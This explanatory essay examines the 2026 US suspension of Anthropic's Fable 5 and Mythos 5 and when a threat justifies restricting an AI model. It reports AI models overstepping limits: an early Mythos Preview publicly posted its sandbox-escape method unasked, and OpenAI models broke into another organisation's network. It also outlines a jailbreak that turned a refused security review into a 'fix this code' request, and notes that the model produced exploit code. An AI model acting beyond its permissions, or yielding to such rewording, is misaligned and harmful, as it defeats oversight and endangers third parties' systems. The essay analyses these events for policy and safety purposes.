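# Whether a Safety Threat from a Frontier AI Model Could Justify Restricting It, and How the Threat Would Be Verified

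## What counts as a threat from an AI model, and what restricting one means

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude family of AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came without details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to prompt the model that gets past its safeguards, and the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. The order raised the question of what would have to be true of any AI model, and who would have to check it, before anyone could rightly restrict the model.

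Both are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. General-purpose means that the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, so a developer cannot easily remove a dangerous ability and sell the model without it. The level of ability that counts as frontier changes with every release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, uses the description "particularly capable general-purpose AI", which is adequate for a survey but would be hard to apply in a law. A US government order of 2 June 2026 on the review of frontier models relies on the term "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not define it. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, predicts that the definition will come from a classified process.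 Developers can ask the government whether a given model falls within the order, but outsiders may never learn what the threshold is.

### Why ability alone does not settle it

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A model's abilities affect both but don't fully determine either. To judge the danger, one has to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, who has access to it, and what those people could use instead. Safeguards here are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training to refuse, filters, monitoring and identity checks.

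*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out how the four fit together for one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who wants to cause large-scale harm. The paper first estimates how long the attack would take such a person without the model, and how many people would put in that much time. It then estimates the same for a version of the model with no safeguards. Next, a red team, people whose job is to make the safeguards fail, tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the hours it needs are added to the time the attack would take. The risk the model adds is the resulting risk minus the risk that existed without the model.

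Suppose an attack takes 40 weeks of work without the model and 10 weeks with it, but getting past the safeguards adds another 25. The attacker now needs 35 weeks, and few people who were put off by 40 weeks would go ahead at 35. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards in one week, the total drops to 11. The model becomes far more dangerous without gaining any new ability. A single jailbreak can therefore matter a great deal, though it may not matter at all if it unlocks only things that never saved the attacker any time. These calculations depend on the accuracy of their inputs. Clymer and colleagues take some of theirs from surveys of experts, and it is hard to see how else one could estimate how many people would spend 11 weeks preparing a mass killing.

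How dangerous a model is depends as much on who can use it as on its safeguards. Anthropic launched its two models together three days before the June order. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was released for general use with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A test of raw ability cannot show which is more dangerous, because Mythos 5 will do more for its users but Fable 5 is open to almost anybody.

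The last component depends on two terms, baseline and uplift. The baseline is the set of other tools already available to a person, including older AI models. Uplift is how much more the person can do with the model than with the baseline. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap. The job takes two hours with a printed manual and an hour and a half with a chatbot, so the uplift is half an hour saved. If people with no help never finish the job, comparing the chatbot with no help would wrongly credit it with the whole repair.

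Developers write this comparison into their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which counts only "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Researchers measure uplift with an uplift study, which compares how well one group does a task with the model and another does it without. Anthropic also relied on a baseline in June, when it defended Fable 5 by saying that other public models could find the same software flaws.

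Baselines can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an increase in risk look too small. If each new chatbot saves ten minutes more than the one before, no single release looks like much of a change, but three releases together save half an hour. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive model releases may each add an acceptable amount of risk while the total climbs.

The baseline for comparison also differs between groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would need to get an adequate substitute for a withheld model, whether by stealing it, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. If a group finds substitutes at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). That is also the share of the model's usefulness that a public release would add for the group at that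 date. The paper's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, release would therefore add about 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, while casual wrongdoers with hardly any substitutes would gain nearly all of it. The rates are assumptions, so these figures don't describe any real model, but the formula shows that a spy agency may be able to get a substitute elsewhere when a casual wrongdoer can't.

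### Three kinds of threat

The June order concerned help with cyberattacks. Mythos Preview, a forerunner that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, found a flaw that nobody had noticed in 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* puts the computing cost of the 1,000 runs involved at $20,000. The ability to find such flaws is called dual use because a system's owner can use it to fix them and an intruder can use it to break in. It is hard to tell from a request alone which use is intended. According to Anthropic, the disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 consisted of little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

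Help with biological or chemical weapons differs from other threats because the feared event is rare but could be enormous, and its rarity leaves little direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. That is a weaker finding than showing that the models do help novices, though newspapers and politicians may confuse the two.

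The third threat is that the model itself acts against its operators' wishes, even without a malicious user. When Anthropic's researchers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and send a message to a colleague, it did so. It also posted details of the method on public websites, which they had not asked it to do. Such episodes fall far short of what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, but they are the reason people take that possibility seriously.

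The four components need some adjusting here. The model's own access to systems matters more than who can use it, and the availability of other tools does not make it less dangerous. The danger also begins before the model has any customers, so holding back its release does not address the risk from internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only once Anthropic's own staff were using the model under monitoring.

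### Restrictions, from mildest to most severe

A restriction is any measure that limits a model's use. The main forms can be ranked roughly by severity, though a long delay can be more severe than a short withdrawal.

1. Tighter filters. Developers run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. With Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic blocked answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and in most cases let a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, reply instead. The price is false alarms, and Anthropic conceded that many users found the safeguards too broad.

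2. Limited access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

3. Delayed release. In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a weaker version of its language model GPT-2, for fear that the larger ones would flood the world with plausible misinformation, a fear that Understanding AI now calls overblown. A developer can also open access in stages, which, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, allows developers and defenders to watch how people take up the model at each step.

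4. Withdrawal of a model already in use, as in June 2026.

5. A halt to training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. One reason was an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and another was early evidence that a coming model might cross the company's highest threshold for cyber ability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks at Anthropic after two incidents of its own. In those, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds, the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. A halt need not follow an accident, however. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,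 put back the training of its next model by at least six weeks in November to improve security and alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers intend), and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted it.

The developer can undo all of these restrictions as long as it keeps the model on its own computers. It can remove filters, admit people from a waiting list, or resume a training run. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that both withdrawn models were back after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. A restriction can still do harm before it is lifted. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and during a withdrawal an attacker may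 use a flaw that a defender with access to the model would have repaired.

Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model independently. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host that keeps a model to itself can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and shut the model down. The host can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and the new owner can remove the safeguards and pass the result on. Websites that distribute models can still delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers but not much of one for determined people. Theft of the weights would have the same effect as release, though Bengio and colleagues write that there was no confirmed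 public case of it as of December 2025.

A government that wrongly restricts a hosted model can lift the restriction in a few weeks, but a developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. This is a reason to require more checking before weights are released. It does not show that releasing them is wrong, since open weights also let people keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to a neglected language, or audit it independently, and a ban would lose those benefits.

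### Three questions that people run together

People who say that the June order was right or wrong may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether any threat from an AI model could justify restricting it. The second is whether the evidence in a particular case shows that the model poses such a threat. The third is whether the authority acted well, meaning that it used a lawful power, gave its reasons and went no further than it had to.

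Informed people can agree that a safety threat could justify restricting a model, yet disagree about whether a particular model poses one. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found cybersecurity specialists divided. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the model "a big deal", but his assessment was well short of apocalyptic. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors thought it was more or less what they had expected, but neither he nor Martin argued that a company must release whatever it builds.

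In June, Anthropic wrote that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but denied that a narrow jailbreak showed Fable 5 to be unsafe and complained that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The complaint about the process could hold even if Anthropic was wrong about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything that Mythos 5 can do, the threat would have been real, but a letter without specifics might still have been a poor way to deal with it.

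A restriction can also be justified even if the threat turns out not to be real. An official who clears a railway station after a bomb warning has done nothing wrong if the suspicious bag proves harmless. The official should be judged on what they knew at the time, and on whether the station reopened once someone had checked the bag.

People most often assume that an opponent has answered no to the first question, and a few opponents have. Someone might think restrictions are never worth imposing, because serious attackers will find substitutes anyway, and still accept that a particular model would help a novice make a weapon. The same person could even grant that officials had applied the law openly and with restraint, while wanting it repealed.

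## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched both off that Friday night. They were the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and anything that looked like distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, the group of organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

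Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the company's evidence that the public version was safe. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding faults, without producing a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, did make progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and said that ruling out such jailbreaks is probably impossible. The company had therefore never promised that Fable's safeguards would always hold, and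 the later dispute was over how much one particular failure mattered.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected. Relations between the two were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court.

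There was also friction over who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

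### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Glasswing. In the week of the launch, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way round them. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

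In that version, the warning was almost accidental. In Axios's version, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon does not discuss such conversations. Officials had already begun an inquiry of sorts by Thursday if they asked for the check, but they had only a tip if Jassy raised the matter himself.

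On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down, and Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. President Trump had signed off on the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

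Lutnick's ban applied only to foreigners' use of the models. US export rules treat letting a foreigner use a controlled technology as exporting it, even inside the United States, so the ban covered immigrants, visitors and Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the company turned both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed on.

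### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to be the only outside expert who read Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes how the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws and on some new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, in several manual steps.

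A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses, as Kahn points out in *'Fix this code'* (2026). Moussouris denies that asking for such repairs was a bypass, since defenders do so every day. Anthropic's account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), differs slightly. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it describes Amazon's technique as a way into that margin.

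Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only a small number of minor, already known flaws. Its 30 June account added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Such code is closer to what an intruder needs, so leaving it out made the finding look milder than it was. The gap between the two statements may be smaller than it seems, because a script that tests a repair often works by attempting the attack the repair should stop. Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit code could be the same thing, though neither of them has said so.

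Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and Anthropic named eight: those three, GPT-5.4, and its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Security professionals who signed an open letter against the order made a similar claim about rival models, though Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

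Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models. If Haiku can write the exploit, Amazon's researchers could have got it without Fable 5, whose uplift in that instance was roughly zero. But Anthropic ran these tests itself with a large financial stake in the result, and it published neither the prompts nor the number of attempts. Even full disclosure would not fix another limit of the tests, which is that the flaws were too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. The same wording might have produced a different comparison on a hard target, where the abilities of a Mythos-class model would count. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no cyber ability unique to Mythos. The public record doesn't contradict this, but it also contains no test on hard targets.

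### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By 18 June, Politico had reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

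On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The version with fewer safeguards thus returned first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Anthropic was still discussing access for the rest of its Glasswing partners at home and abroad, which may be why S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial.

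To reach this point, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too limited to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%. The difference would matter if someone kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting through, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks.

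Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the fix barely hinders an attacker. It hinders honest users more, because the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this increase but did not say how large it was.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. She had also written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that stops it 99 times in 100, unless she meant something stricter by "meaningfully". In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she concentrates on the loss to defenders. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use the weaker model whenever the filter blocks defensive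 work. She gives no measurements, and the size of the loss is difficult to judge without a count of wrongly blocked requests before and after the change.

Anthropic also reported a judgement from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but it published no CAISI results alongside this statement. If Anthropic described the judgement fairly, it is awkward for the department, because it also covers the safeguards that Fable 5 had on 12 June. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the department had treated one gap as reason enough to deny every foreigner access to the model.

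On the same day Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

1. It will give officials earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
2. It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and let officials see its threat reports before publication.
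3. It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and supply computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and none comes with a date or a penalty. The second is the most relevant to June, when the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive. But it covers only "significant" jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not think this one was significant, so the company could have kept the promise without passing on Amazon's finding. Partly for this reason, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

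### Where the accounts conflict

Nobody disputes that a reworded request got Fable 5 to do work it had just refused, that Amazon told both Anthropic and the government, or that officials asked for the model's removal before they sent the letter. The two sides disagree about how long before the letter officials first asked. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" and giving no further details. An administration official said the government had been trying since early Friday to get Anthropic to pull the model. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about a jailbreak and only the later call raised national security, but that is a guess. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., and the letter came almost three hours after that, so Anthropic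 had most of an afternoon, which is still very little time to fix a safeguard and test the repair.

It is also unclear what officials wanted. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, gave the fullest official version in a post that the blogger thezvi reproduces with commentary. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Sacks says he believes this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. Thezvi objects that "fix" could mean blocking one technique, which is easy, or guaranteeing that nobody will ever find another like it, which is impossible. The government eventually accepted a filter for one technique together with the four commitments, so either it had never wanted more or it settled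 for less than it had asked for.

On 12 June Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, yet in the same statement it discussed a report that it had read. These facts are consistent because Amazon had told the company about its findings directly, and Anthropic had to infer that officials were acting on the same document.

Sacks argued that only guardrails separate Fable from Mythos, so if they fail, people who should never have had Mythos's abilities get them. He thought Anthropic was in no position to dismiss such a failure after publicly warning how dangerous those abilities were. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had reached. This is the best reply to Anthropic's comparison tests. GPT-5.5 may produce the same output as Fable 5 did for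 Amazon, but getting past its safeguards gives someone only GPT-5.5's abilities, while getting past Fable's would, by Sacks's argument, give them Mythos's. That is a decent reason for an official who has just heard of the jailbreak, and can't tell whether it is narrow or wide, to want the model offline for a few days while somebody checks. The reason weakens once the check shows that the technique yields only what older models can do.

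Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, and her reading supports the company. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She is not neutral on export controls, though, having spent years helping to renegotiate an international agreement that had accidentally covered defensive security work. Kahn cites an unnamed source who believed that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have helped bring about the order. Her politics don't determine whether she described the report accurately, and anyone else with a copy could check her description.

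Officials have also given more than one reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who attributed the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had got hold of Mythos. Nolan adds that it was unclear what evidence the government had for this, and that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), however, the White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic some weeks before to cut off a telecommunications company, and said Anthropic had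 quickly done so. The spokesperson may have meant only the conversations about Fable 5; otherwise, these accounts conflict.

The order's terms fit a concern about foreign access better than one about a jailbreak. The order let Americans keep using Amazon's technique, and it covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. This is only weak evidence of motive, since officials may have chosen export controls because they were the fastest power available.

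On 11 June, the day that Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing the head of the NSA. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that an unnamed US official later gave a milder version. In a joint test with intelligence agencies, the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, which does not mean that it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official referred only to Anthropic's "Mythos model", and Mythos 5 had been out for two days when Warner spoke, so the test may well have involved its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The Associated Press did not link the test to the order. The test might help explain why officials acted so quickly on a warning about Fable 5, but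 no official has said that it did.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that the rules did not require them to. He did not describe what the evaluation had found, and nobody has said who carried it out if CAISI did not. If CAISI did carry it out before 12 June, it is hard to see how its researchers could also have thought the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, unless they judged that even a small gap was too much for a model this capable.

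Amazon's report might settle part of this, because it may contain a comparison of the models made without Anthropic's involvement. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave their requests to Mythos and Opus as well as to Fable 5. Neither Amazon nor the government published the report during the standoff, and the government did not publish its own evaluation or its grounds for suspecting Chinese access.

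## The case for restricting a model before harm is proven

Officials explained the June order by describing what foreign users might do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and named no attack that had already happened. Supporters of early restriction argue that a restriction does not require a past attack, because a frontier model could do harm that is fast, very large and irreversible, and an authority that waits for victims will act too late. They add that the authority can lift a mistaken restriction once someone shows that the model is harmless.

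### What officials argued in June

"Fable is Mythos with guardrails," David Sacks wrote the day after the order, in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a blogger's collection of reactions. On that view, he did not need to show that Amazon's researchers had obtained anything terrible. The guardrails had failed once and nobody in government could yet say how badly, which was reason enough to restrict access while they found out. Anthropic replied that the researchers had never reached the capabilities the guardrails were meant to block.

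Sacks called the jailbreak serious because of the capabilities the guardrails were meant to block. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also presented the order as temporary. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that he wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

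Sacks's statement that Anthropic had to patch any vulnerability, "big or small", is harder to defend than the rest of his post. Officials had asked Anthropic to repair this vulnerability or withdraw the model, and if they asked that for every small fault, no model would stay online for long. Few people would object if he meant only that a company should repair its faults.

In his letter to Amodei, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised a more specific fear, that Anthropic's models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter. A later order could not reverse this harm. A spy agency that used Mythos to break into a network would keep whatever it copied. It could also distil Mythos into another model that would keep working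 after Anthropic switched off the original.

Some officials relied as much on Anthropic's conduct as on the jailbreak. One told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. Anthropic's side denies that it refused to fix anything, and a dismissive manner does not make a model dangerous. But officials who can't test a model depend on its developer to investigate warnings, and they have less reason to wait if the developer seems to dismiss a warning before looking into it.

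Fox Business also reported that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If officials believed that on 12 June, a quick shutdown was the natural response. Anthropic and Moussouris, however, both describe something far narrower.

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive on this point. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) writes that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice because it stops foreigners' access first and lets officials "adjudicate the technical merits later". Such precaution still depends on a factual claim. Rozenshtein points out that to justify cutting off all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

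One of the order's harshest critics accepts part of this reasoning. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi calls the takedown deeply stupid but thinks Anthropic should have complied once officials refused to change their position. That would have set a precedent for developers to take a model down while they resolve the dispute with officials. Thezvi expects that some company will one day insist that everything is fine and be very wrong, and wants developers to be in the habit of complying by then.

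### Precaution without a particular finding

Other people want precaution for reasons unrelated to any single jailbreak. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down AI development. They worry that these do not exist yet and that nobody will be able to improvise them in an emergency.

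Amodei also holds a version of this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from days before the June order. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers, and thinks the government should likewise be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. He would confine this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He would also require an outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

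Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He uses it to explain why legislating early is hard, since a law written too soon may target the wrong danger. The dilemma also supports temporary restrictions, which an authority can impose early and change once it knows more.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further than Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland expects contested judgement calls whenever a government blocks a model, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still thinks the government should have that power, because the alternative is to trust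 companies to weigh the risks of their own products in the public's interest.

People can support precaution without supporting the June order. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office stated that the federal government "cannot be passive". In the same letter, the senators objected to the process and secrecy of the action against Anthropic.

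### A threshold for acting

All these people are weighing a possible loss against the cost of preventing it, and a short formula makes the weighing explicit. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Let r be the share of that loss that the restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction, including the defensive work that people can no longer do with the model. A restriction is worthwhile when

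p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold, p*, above which the chance of a real threat is high enough to act on:

p* = C / (r × L)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the restriction costs 1 unit and the loss would be 100. If the restriction would prevent half of the loss, r is 0.5 and the threshold is 2%. If it would prevent only a twentieth, r is 0.05 and the threshold rises to 20%. At an r of 0.01 the threshold reaches 100%, and at any lower r the restriction costs more than it saves even if the threat is certain.

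Two people can therefore agree that a jailbreak has a 10% chance of being dangerous, agree on the size of the loss and the downsides of a restriction, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks the restriction would prevent half the loss and the other thinks it would prevent a twentieth. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 is about how much a restriction would help, though the two sides usually say they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

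Officials assumed a high r. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would leave an attacker who lost access to it with no comparable alternative. The security expert Bruce Schneier assumed a lower r. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes his view that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* includes a report that, while the controls were still in force, the Chinese security firm 360 unveiled a tool called Tulongfeng and said it could compete with Mythos. A vendor's claim is weak evidence of what its tool can do, but even a weaker substitute lowers r. r is probably also lower for the spy agencies that Lutnick named than for casual criminals, who have fewer substitutes.

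The two sides may have had different threats in mind. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, r was close to zero for what Amazon's researchers obtained. For a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities, r could have been much higher, at least until a rival caught up. On 12 June officials could not tell which kind of jailbreak they faced, so a low r for the first did not rule out acting against the second.

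Delay is also more valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, because attackers who later get a comparable model will find less to attack. An administration official told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first, so that it could make sure its own national security systems were hardened enough. If nobody repairs anything during a three-month delay, the same attacks happen three months late and r is close to zero.

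This counts against the June order, because it took the tool away from people who would have made the repairs. Moussouris argues that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. A restriction that spares trusted defenders therefore has a lower C and probably a higher r than one that cuts off everybody. The government moved towards such a restriction on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

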